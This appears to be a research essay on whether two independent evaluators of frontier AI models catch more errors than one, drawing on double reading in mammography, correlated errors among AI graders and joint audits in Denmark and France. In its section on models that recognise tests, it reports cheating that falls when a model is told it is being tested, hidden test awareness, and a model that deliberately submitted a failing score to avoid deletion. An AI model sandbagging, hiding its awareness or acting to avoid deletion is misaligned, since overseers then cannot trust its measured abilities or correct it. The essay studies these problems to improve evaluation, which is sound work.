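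This doesn't mean that Norway should have recalled the dismissed women too. That would have added 30,242 recalls to the 19,780 that the programme made, to find at most 394 cancers (the 117 interval cancers and 277 that the next screening found), or at least 77 recalls per cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest an intermediate option of screening dismissed women again after one year instead of two. By the same reasoning, an AI model that one evaluator flagged and an arbitrator cleared should be reassessed sooner than one that both evaluators cleared, even if the arbitrator was right.

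### A second reader of a different kind

Two radiologists have similar training and look for similar signs, which may be why they miss some of the same cancers. An AI system that reads mammograms might miss different ones. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, tested this fairly directly. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, in which two radiologists and a commercial AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The radiologists were blind to each other's readings and to the AI's. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's markings in view and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

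| Readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Of the 269 cancers that at least one reader flagged, two radiologists together missed 19, and one radiologist paired with the AI missed 8. The AI alone did almost as well as two radiologists, with about half as many recalls, so the mixed pair may have done better because the AI was a good reader rather than because its mistakes differed from the radiologist's.

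Data from a German study can roughly separate the two explanations. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women. The three readers together found 115 cancers. An average radiologist missed about 27 of these and the AI missed 13, so the AI was the better single reader. If errors were independent, two average radiologists would both have missed about 6 of the cancers, but they both missed 10. A radiologist and the AI would both have missed about 3, but they both missed 4 or 5. The AI's errors therefore seem to have overlapped less with the radiologists' errors than the radiologists' errors did with each other. These numbers are small, though, and exclude cancers that all three readers missed.

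Four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found were invasive, but all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly. Adding the AI as a third reader raised recalls from 689 to 838, or about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. Replacing a radiologist with the AI would have been cheaper, but it would have missed some cancers that only that radiologist caught.

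A different kind of reader is also useful only if the arbitrators accept its findings. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with a Google AI system on past mammograms from 45,602 women, and had 22 working readers arbitrate the cases in pairs. More than three years of follow-up showed which women later developed interval cancers. Before arbitration, a radiologist or the AI had flagged 32.4% of those women, about twice the 15.4% that two human readers had flagged. Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage, reducing the figures to 8.8% and 5.9%.

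In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The researchers could check the AI's marks in 84 of these cases. In 36, it had not marked the right place, so the arbitrators had no good reason to agree with it. In another 24, it had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. Overruling the AI was still right far more often than wrong, since the arbitrators also overruled it on 2,307 women without cancer.

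Dembrower and colleagues saw signs of the same scepticism in Stockholm. They suspect that radiologists in the consensus discussion were inclined to dismiss a mammogram that only the AI had flagged, because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. In a later paper, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, they found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. One would expect this if radiologists required stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags.

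This problem may be smaller for AI evaluators when the finding is a working exploit, because the arbitrator can rerun it. Findings that rest on judgement, such as whether a model's advice would help somebody make a weapon, are more like a mark on a mammogram, which the arbitrator can't check so directly.

The largest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report results for 105,915 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI sorted the mammograms by risk, sent the riskier ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist, and total reading work fell by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance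 in breast screening*.

The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the double-reading group had 1.76. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's aim. Screening found 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the double-reading group, with the same rate of false alarms.

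The AI group's higher sensitivity is encouraging but does not prove that it had fewer dangerous misses. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening finds, so it also rises when screening finds more harmless ones. That explanation seems less likely here, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which are the more obvious candidates for overdiagnosis.

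MASAI has an advantage over the Dutch and English studies because its radiologists knew which system they were working in. If working without a second radiologist made them more careful, or the AI's markings made them less careful, the results include that effect. The results show that a programme can drop the second radiologist for most mammograms without a large increase in interval cancers, provided that an AI chooses which mammograms and helps with the reading.

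MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD do not show what an independent second examiner of a different kind would add. In MASAI, the AI sorted the cases and also influenced the radiologists who read them, so their judgements were not independent of the AI's. ScreenTrustCAD kept the initial readings separate, but every woman had all three readings, so interval cancers cannot be compared between reading methods. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, also warn that the larger and more precise gains in detection come from studies without randomisation, where differences between the groups of women could explain some of the benefit. A better test would randomise women to two blinded radiologists or to one blinded radiologist and one AI, and count the interval cancers in each group.

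## How two examiners come to share the same errors

Two examiners can arrive at the same wrong answer in three ways. One may see the other's answer and go along with it. They may use the same methods, which fail on the same cases. Or something neither controls, such as a short deadline or a model that hides its ability, may lead both to the wrong answer. Each problem needs a different remedy, so a regulator who picks the wrong one could pay for a second evaluator with very little benefit.

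### Seeing the other examiner's answer

English breast screening centres use software that can hide the first reader's decision from the second reader, who then sees only the word "Entered". Some centres switch this setting on and others don't. Cooper and colleagues used this difference in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* to compare outcomes for 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, about a third of whom had a blinded second reader.

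| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader disagrees when the first wants a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| First reader's recall rate | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader's recall rate | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Final recall rate | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

Second readers were more likely to want to recall a woman if they could see that the first reader wanted to. Seeing that the first reader had cleared her had no such effect. Among women at their first screening, second readers wanted to recall about 2.3% of those the first reader had cleared, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. First readers clear about 95% of women, so one more clearance gives the second reader little information. A clean report on an AI model that came close to a threshold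 is more informative, and I expect it to influence a second evaluator more.

In England, disagreements between the two readers go to arbitration, but if the second reader copies the first's decision to recall a woman, most centres recall her without anyone looking again. With blinding, the odds of a final recall were about 13% lower for a woman of average age who had been to screening before. The difference in cancers found was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years, was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without. Blinding therefore seems to have prevented some false alarms without much effect on missed cancers.

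Something other than blinding may explain part of this. First readers also recalled fewer women where second readers were blinded, even though first readers make their decisions before there is another one to see. If whatever caused that 0.26-point difference affected second readers equally, it would explain more than half of their 0.45-point difference. The centres that use blinding may have more experienced readers, or first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision. But the fall in final recalls was about as large in the six centres that used both arrangements. The evidence of copying is also stronger than the evidence on recall rates. If second readers at the blinded centres were just less inclined to recall women, they should also have recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader had cleared, and they didn't.

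A study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) had a better design. Over two years and 87,487 screenings, a programme in the south of the Netherlands alternated monthly between blinded and non-blinded reading, so differences between centres can't explain the results. Either reader could send a woman for tests without arbitration. According to Cooper and colleagues, sensitivity was 75.5% without blinding and 83.1% with it, and interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 screenings. False alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6%.

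The rule for handling disagreements can explain why blinding raised recalls in the Netherlands and apparently lowered them in England. A more independent second reader adds recalls if either reader can order one, but gives arbitrators more cases to dismiss if disagreements go to arbitration. The Dutch researchers later had third readers arbitrate the old disagreements, and sensitivity was 76% with blinding and 72.7% without. Arbitration thus lost more than half of the sensitivity that blinding had gained.

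The Dutch result also implies that second readers deferred to clearances, because one recall was enough in that system and copying recalls alone would not have changed the outcome. English second readers showed no sign of deferring to clearances, perhaps because overruling one only sent the case to arbitration, while in the Dutch system it sent the woman to hospital. Neither study tested that explanation.

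But blinding removed only a small part of the overlap between readers, who still flagged many of the same harmless shadows when they couldn't see each other's decisions. The English counts imply that blinded readers agreed in flagging about 9,000 women in whom screening found no cancer. If their false alarms had been independent, they would have coincided in only about 640 women. The correlation ρ between their false alarms was about 0.56 with blinding and 0.62 without.

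AI evaluators often get the other examiner's answer from the developer. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied primarily on general trends and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model then cites METR's findings as consistent with the company's own assessment. METR was open about its process, and a developer knows things that an outsider could not find out in a few weeks. But agreement between METR and Anthropic is weaker evidence than agreement between two blinded readers, because METR's conclusion rests partly on Anthropic's data.

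### Using the same methods

Two evaluators who never communicate may still run the same benchmark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent mistakes by AI models into three types: the model got the answer wrong, the grader rejected a right answer (often because it was in an unexpected mathematical form), or the benchmark itself had a faulty question or solution. Only the first type reflects the model's ability. When experts regraded the answers, they found that leading physics benchmarks were nearly saturated. An evaluator using the original questions and graders would have underrated the models, and a second evaluator using the same materials would have confirmed the error.

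Prompts and scaffolds can cause the same problem. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes three runs in which capable models failed for reasons unrelated to their ability. In one, the prompt did not help the model keep track of options it had already rejected. In the others, the model gave a correct answer without the wording or section headings the automatic grader checked for. All three runs counted as failures, and only someone who read the transcripts could see why.

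Evaluators are increasingly sharing such tools. AISI publishes Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, and announced in June 2026 that it was releasing more of the software behind its own tests. It has also agreed to share best practices with its Australian counterpart. Sharing probably makes evaluators' errors more similar, but it may still be worthwhile because good tools also reduce errors. Suppose two evaluators with homemade tools each miss 30% of dangers, with ρ = 0.2. By the formula given earlier, about 13% of dangers get past both. If shared tools cut each evaluator's miss rate to 20% but raise ρ to 0.5, 12% get past both, so the pair does slightly better even though the second evaluator adds less.

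Briefings from the developer can also steer two evaluators toward the same conclusions. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment primarily on one task, which involved training a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and interview. Another evaluator with the same briefing would have started with much the same view of the model's strengths.

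Evaluators also hire from a small field, so their staff are likely to have read the same papers and to think of the same attacks. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters in AI evaluation. Knight and Leveson's programmers at two universities made the same mistakes, which suggests that hiring from different institutions is not enough to prevent shared errors.

### How often AI graders make the same mistakes

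Tests of AI agents produce far more text than people can read, so evaluators often have language models grade it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which one AI model probed the new model's behaviour and another scored the results. The earlier Claude Mythos 5 did the scoring and much of the probing. Two evaluators whose AI graders make the same mistakes could share errors even if their tests are completely different.

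In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

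Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade others. The graders gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. They gave too little credit to stronger models, because a grader can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. The second mistake is more worrying in a dangerous capability assessment, where the new model may well be stronger than any available grader.

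Agreement on wrong answers is not quite the ρ used earlier, which measures how often two examiners are wrong on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average ρ between two models was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent graders who would give the same amount of information:

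effective number of graders = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the nine graders are worth about 2.2 independent graders. Adding more graders of the same kind could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. Two such graders are worth about 1.4 independent graders.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was no better than its best single member. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall. The same calculation of effective votes gave 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, so people seem to be considerably more independent than models.

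Newer models still seem to share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but the average ρ between them was 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Using models from different companies made almost no difference. The average ρ between leading models was 0.42 when they came from different companies and 0.40 when they all came from Google.

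Pairing a leading model with a much weaker open-weight one (a model that anyone can download and run) reduced ρ to 0.07. Whether mixing models improved the final verdict depended on the task. On the general dataset, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, and a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time. On a safety dataset, where the leading models were individually right only 71% of the time, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three leading models together scored 68.0%. That comparison used only 300 examples, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, one would expect independence to matter more where the best graders are unreliable.

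A different type of automated grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models built specifically to make decisions and found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors. Both types may read instructions too literally or not know conventions that the human raters took for granted. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

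The example closest to a dangerous capability assessment is in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), where three leading models rated how severe an AI agent's harmful actions were. Their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But every time an agent took a harmful step and then escalated it, all three rated the sequence two levels too low, because their ratings reflected the worst single action and not what came after. Two evaluators who each used a different one of these models would have agreed with each other and missed every escalation.

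None of these experiments measured ρ between whole evaluation teams. Graders' errors also matter less for findings that a computer can check, such as a working exploit. Checking graders against examples that people have labelled can reveal some shared mistakes. AISI checked an AI monitor that looks for cheating in test transcripts against cases that staff had identified by hand. AISI used these cases to estimate how many the monitor missed, and reported the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

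### Facing the same obstacle

Two evaluators with different methods can still fail together if they have the same limits on time and access. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. To do so, it would have needed to develop more hard tasks. A second evaluator with the same deadline would probably have run out of hard tasks too, unless it already had its own.

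A developer's safeguards can obstruct every outside tester. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers ran benchmarks on Claude Fable 5, its safeguards blocked some of the questions. Testers could count these as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. One testing company recorded the older model being used on about 8% of tasks. Neither option shows what Fable 5 could have done, and the difference between its measured and actual abilities is likely to be largest in cybersecurity and biology, where the safeguards are strictest. Adding more testers would not have solved the problem, because the version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, was not publicly available.

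### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use, which would give every evaluator whose tests it recognises a misleading result. Evaluators can't easily tell how often this happens, partly because models don't always mention their suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but voiced this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and voiced this in 11%. An evaluator who counted only remarks about being tested would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

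Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show no steady trend in how often models voice suspicion that they are being tested. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicion significantly more than earlier models. The card for Mythos 5 describes significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always voice. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 voiced suspicion about as often as previous models.

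Anthropic also looks for unspoken awareness by examining the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how an AI investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal states, and an AI judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached the level at which awareness was linked to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These transcripts come from tests of behaviour, which are often contrived, so the rate in capability tests could be quite different. cheema objects that the system card does not estimate whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to adjust the results.

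*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some early evidence on the size of the effect. peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result for Fable 5.2 is real, two evaluators whose tests were obviously tests would both have reported that the model was much more honest than users would find it.

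Cheating is a behaviour, not an ability. When a model recognises a test, evaluators miss a capability only if the model also holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the right answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1. So models can underperform on purpose, but there is little evidence that they do so in real assessments. I find this only moderately reassuring, since successful underperformance would look like a lack of ability. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognise a test.

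A second evaluator would help only if the model failed to recognise that evaluator's tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and underperforms in all of those. If its chances of recognising the two evaluators' tests were independent, it would still fool both 64% of the time. If both tests had the same telltale signs, such as an oddly empty file system, it could fool both up to 80% of the time, and at 80% the second evaluator would add nothing.

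### What blinding, different methods and better access can fix

Blinding stops evaluators from copying each other. Each evaluator only has to submit a sealed report before seeing the other's. The Dutch results suggest that this can prevent a meaningful number of misses. But the English readers' false alarms were almost as correlated when the readers were blinded as when they weren't, so I don't expect blinding alone to make two AI evaluators independent.

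Different methods can reduce the errors that come from shared benchmarks, scaffolds and graders if they differ enough. Switching to another company's leading model as grader helps very little. Having people grade a sample of the transcripts, or building a new set of tasks, seems much more promising. Different methods can also help with test recognition if one evaluator builds a more realistic environment. They can't recover answers that a developer's safeguards block, or make up for a deadline that is too short for either evaluator.

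Only the developer can remove those obstacles, by giving evaluators more time and a version of the model without safeguards. Access to the model's internal activity would also let an outside evaluator look for signs that the model recognizes a test without saying so, as Anthropic does. But one evaluator's access may not help another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information than its earlier summaries, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so another evaluator could not check most of the evidence behind the published conclusions.

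Giving evaluators better access can also undermine blinding. Developers tend to hand over their own scores and explanations along with the model, and an evaluator who reads those first is like a second reader who has seen the first reader's decision. A developer could avoid this by providing the model and raw test transcripts at the start and withholding its own conclusions until the evaluator has submitted a verdict.

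## Whether two examiners each do less, and what joint audits achieved

Blinding and different methods help only if both evaluators do the work. An evaluator who knows someone else is checking might free-ride, running fewer attempts or building a cruder scaffold and relying on the other to catch whatever it misses. The Dutch mammogram researchers allowed for this, cautioning that their first readers might have read differently without a second reader as a safety net.

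Auditing has the longest record of two examiners sharing a job. An auditor checks whether a company's published accounts are free of serious errors and fraud. The two firms in a joint audit sign a single opinion, so an outsider can't easily see which firm did what. Denmark required joint audits of listed companies from 1930 to 2005, and France has required them since 1966.

### Why sharing a loss can reduce effort

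A made-up example shows how free-riding works. Suppose that an auditor puts in h units of effort, that each unit costs 1, and that the expected loss from errors the auditor overlooks is 400/h. More effort always reduces the loss, but by less and less. Going from 10 to 11 units saves about 3.6, while going from 30 to 31 saves only about 0.4. An auditor who works alone and bears the whole loss will try to minimise:

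total cost = h + 400/h

One more unit of effort costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by about 400/h², so the auditor adds effort until h² = 400. At that point, h = 20 and the expected loss is 20.

Now suppose that two auditors check the same accounts, that only their total effort H matters, and that each bears half of any loss. Another unit of effort still costs the auditor who supplies it 1, but it saves that auditor only 200/H². Both stop adding effort when H² = 200, so they supply about 14 units between them and the expected loss rises to about 28. This happens because each auditor ignores the half of the benefit that goes to the other, even if neither is lazy or dishonest.

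If each auditor bears the full loss, perhaps because a scandal would ruin both their reputations, their combined effort only returns to 20 units, the same as one auditor working alone. Ten units each is stable, but so is 20 from one auditor and none from the other, because an auditor who sees the other supplying 20 has no reason to add more.

| Who bears the loss | Total effort | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
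| One auditor bears all of it | 20 | 20 |
| Two auditors bear half each | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| One bears 75%, the other 25% | 17.3, all from the first | 23.1 |
| Two auditors each bear the full loss | 20, in any split | 20 |

Real auditors bear only part of the loss, since investors lose money too. If the lone auditor bore 1% of the loss, it would choose only 2 units of effort, and the expected loss would be 200. AI evaluators may be in a similar position, because they would bear very little of the damage from a dangerous capability they missed. How much of the loss evaluators bear could therefore matter more than whether there are one or two.

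The example is pessimistic in another way, because it treats one auditor's effort as a perfect substitute for the other's. Two evaluators who each test the whole model can catch different things. In the earlier illustration, one evaluator missed 30% of dangers. If two evaluators with independent errors replaced that one, and the regulator acted on either report, each could miss almost 55% of dangers before the pair did worse than the original evaluator. If their errors were correlated at ρ = 0.5, the limit would be about 42%. Free-riding would have to be fairly severe to make a second evaluator harmful, though much milder free-riding could make it poor value for money.

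### Partners of different size and skill

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, built a fuller model of free-riding in which the audit firms can differ. They assumed that a big firm can produce precise evidence at a lower marginal cost than a small one, and that it bears a larger share of the losses, such as lawsuits and lost reputation, when the accounts turn out to be wrong.

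Under these assumptions, two big firms together produce evidence exactly as precise as one big firm alone. A big firm and a small one together produce less precise evidence than the big firm alone, because of free-riding. The result for two big firms resembles the last row of the table, not the row in which the auditors halve the loss. The 75/25 row roughly shows why an unequal pair does worse, although it leaves out the difference in costs.

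The model also predicts that a big firm and a small firm together can charge less than a single big firm if they have similar technology and the big firm bears most of the loss. A joint audit may therefore cost less because the firms did less work. The predicted fee is also lower for two big firms, but Deng and colleagues assume that coordination has no fixed cost and accept that such a cost could reverse this result.

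The result was awkward for the European Commission, which in 2010 had proposed pairing big audit firms with smaller ones. The Commission wanted to help smaller firms compete with the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most large companies.

In 2021, Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani extended the model so that two auditors can make each other more productive, according to the abstract reproduced by Mazars (2022), a large audit firm with French roots. If this effect is strong enough, a joint audit is better and cheaper than a single one. If it is weak, for example because the firms are rivals, coordination problems can make the joint audit worse and more expensive.

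They also found that the best division of work depends on the firms' expertise. Free-riding is most likely when one firm is much more expert than the other, and giving the more expert firm more of the work can then raise quality and reduce costs. When both are similarly expert, an unequal split can do harm. Requiring every pair to share the work equally would therefore suit only some pairs. The same would apply if an experienced cyber evaluator and a newcomer had to produce a joint assessment.

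### How Denmark and France divided the work

Danish law made both auditors liable but left them and the company to decide how to split the audit. H3C's *Joint Audit in France* (2022) quotes a review by the accounting scholar Oliver Marnet on what followed. In more than half of the Danish audits in one survey, a single firm received over 80% of the fees. Marnet argues that such dominance left the minor firm unable to review the other's work critically. (H3C was the French audit regulator's name at the time.)

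In the extreme case in Danish joint audits, one firm did the whole audit, while the other went to a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed the opinion. Danes called the second firm the "lunch auditor". H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* summarises research that found the practice was apparently not widespread, though people came to use the name for joint auditing in general. A Danish guidance note of 1995 recommended that both auditors take part in every phase but set no minimum amount of work for either.

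Denmark passed a law in 2001 that ended its joint audit requirement from 2005. Companies quickly dropped their second auditor. The share of listed companies with a single auditor was 68% in 2005, 82% in 2007 and 98% in 2019. Evidently most of them did not think a second auditor was worth the fee. But managers were choosing how many auditors would check their own accounts, so their preference is weak evidence that investors lost nothing.

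France had similar problems and kept adding rules. In 1993 it banned appointing two auditors from the same firm. It adopted a detailed standard for joint audits in 2007 and published guidance on fair splits in 2007 and 2012. *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits* (2023), by the same researchers as the "lunch auditor" account, traces the different outcomes to how each country's profession responded when large audit networks tried to get around the requirement in the 1980s. The main French association of auditors adopted measures that closed the gaps, while local Danish firms mostly just argued against the networks.

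Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland (2021), in *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, a review for the Dutch finance ministry, set out the French tests for balance:

| Larger firm's share of hours or fees | How the French regulator treats the split |
|---|---|
| Up to 60% | Presumes that it is balanced |
| 60% to 70% | Presumes nothing either way |
| More than 70%, but below 90% | Presumes that it is unbalanced, so the firms must justify it |
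| 90% or more | Always counts it as unbalanced |

Both French firms have to understand the company, assess where serious errors are most likely, and decide how large an error must be to matter. They agree on a plan and divide the detailed checks. Each firm then reviews the other's evidence and conclusions, a step the rules call cross-review, and records in its own files why it is satisfied. They sign one report, but if they disagree, it has to set out both opinions.

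So in a joint audit, the two firms mostly divide the work and review each other's. If one firm picks a sample of invoices and overlooks a fake, the second firm sees only the first firm's records of that sample. In a comparable arrangement for AI, each evaluator would test half of the dangerous capabilities and read the other's transcripts, but neither would try a better scaffold on the other's half.

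Cross-review should discourage free-riding, since each firm knows that a competitor will read its files, but it can become a formality. H3C has prioritized balance and cross-review in its inspections for about 15 years. It reports that the vast majority of joint audits are now balanced and effective, but its inspectors still find faults with cross-reviews.

French liability rules discourage free-riding less than they first appear to. If a fault in the joint opinion contributed to a loss, the victim can demand full compensation from either firm. But the firm that pays can then recover the other's part, and H3C adds that liability insurance covers the risk. Each firm therefore usually bears a share of the loss, as in the second row of the earlier table. Reputational damage is harder to divide, and disciplinary penalties give each firm a stake of its own because the authorities judge each auditor's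 faults separately.

### Whether joint audits found more errors

Researchers rarely know which errors an auditor missed, so they can't calculate a miss rate as they can for mammograms. Most use abnormal accruals instead. Accruals are amounts that a company records before or after the cash changes hands, such as a sale on credit. A manager might record sales too early to make profits look better. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be and treat the difference from the reported figure as a sign of manipulation that the auditor let through.

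One version uses working capital, which is roughly the company's stock and unpaid customer bills minus the short-term bills it owes. Suppose a company had working capital of €50 million last year on sales of €500 million. This year its sales are €600 million, so its working capital should be €60 million if it grew in proportion. If the company reports €75 million, the abnormal part is €15 million, which researchers divide by the company's total assets. The €15 million might come from invented sales, but it might also be extra stock for a product launch. Even an accurate measure of manipulation would partly reflect the managers' honesty rather than the auditors' skill.

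Denmark's abolition of mandatory joint audits let researchers compare companies before and after the change. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit*, studied listed Danish companies outside finance from 2002 to 2010. Companies with two auditors paid higher fees (about 10 to 25% higher, according to Dijkgraaf and colleagues), but their abnormal accruals were not significantly different. The fee premium shrank over time. Lesage and colleagues concluded that better audit quality could not explain the higher fees.

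This is reasonable evidence against the Danish system, but weaker evidence about pairs in which both auditors work hard. In many Danish audits one firm had already been doing most of the work, so replacing the pair with a single firm may have changed little except the fee. Holm and Thinggaard, whose work Dijkgraaf and colleagues review, also surveyed Danish finance chiefs, most of whom saw no difference in quality between a single Big Four auditor and a pair that included one. Finance chiefs see closely how auditors work, but their answers may not reflect frauds that everybody missed.

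Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021), in *Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality*, compared French companies with other European companies in the S&P Europe 350 share index from 2009 to 2016. Their sample excluded financial companies and had 2,013 yearly observations from 16 countries, including 282 from France. After they adjusted for size, profitability, debt and other differences, French companies' abnormal accruals were lower by about 0.5% of assets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

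But the estimate was imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval in which French figures were anywhere from about 1.1% of assets lower to 0.1% higher. The average outside France was 2.6%, so the result is compatible with a reduction of about two fifths or a slight increase. When the researchers left out Britain and Ireland, the French figures were significantly lower. When they kept only countries with legal systems similar to France's, the difference was again insignificant, but only a third of the data remained.

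They also looked at how often companies' profits rose by 2% or less over the previous year. Investors dislike a fall in profits, so an unusual number of tiny increases can mean that managers adjusted the figures upwards. France did worse on this measure, with odds of a tiny increase about 2.4 times as high as elsewhere. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues read this as a sign that joint audits may even reduce quality.

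Slower growth could by itself explain why French companies had more small increases in profit. Their revenues grew by an average of 3.4% a year, compared with 5.1% for the others, and this part of the analysis did not adjust for growth. Lesage and colleagues also used a test of this kind in Denmark and found no link with joint audits. The French result is a reason to doubt that joint audits improve quality much, but it is weak evidence that they do harm.

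In a newer and more favourable study, *Mandated joint audits*, Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026) used a large sample of European companies and found that higher fees in France went together with lower audit risk, the risk that an auditor approves accounts containing a serious error. They found support for this in going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. They concluded that the extra fees pay for extra effort and better audits.

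If they are right, a comparison that looks only at accruals could miss a real improvement. But issuing warnings more readily is an improvement only if enough of the companies that receive them are in danger. A more cautious examiner will miss fewer problems but raise more false alarms, as with recalls after a mammogram.

All comparisons between France and other countries have another weakness, because France differs in more than the number of auditors. For example, French auditors serve fixed six-year terms, so a client can't easily dismiss one who raises an unwelcome concern. This could improve audits even if each company had only one auditor.

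Comparing companies within a country avoids this problem, but the companies that choose joint audits may already differ from the rest. In Sweden, where joint audits are voluntary, Zerni and colleagues found that companies with two auditors had lower abnormal accruals, more cautious accounts and better credit ratings. The second auditor may have improved the accounts, or companies with good accounts may have hired a second auditor to advertise the fact, a motive that came up when Dijkgraaf and colleagues consulted academic experts.

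Dual audits are closer than joint audits to two separate AI assessments, because the term usually means that two auditors each do their own audit and write their own report. *Multiple audit mechanism, audit quality and cost of debt* covers 1,699 yearly observations of listed Egyptian companies from 2009 to 2019. In this sample, dual audits were associated with higher abnormal accruals, while joint audits showed no link with them. Egyptian rules require more than one auditor only in certain circumstances, so the companies with dual audits may have had worse accounts to begin with.

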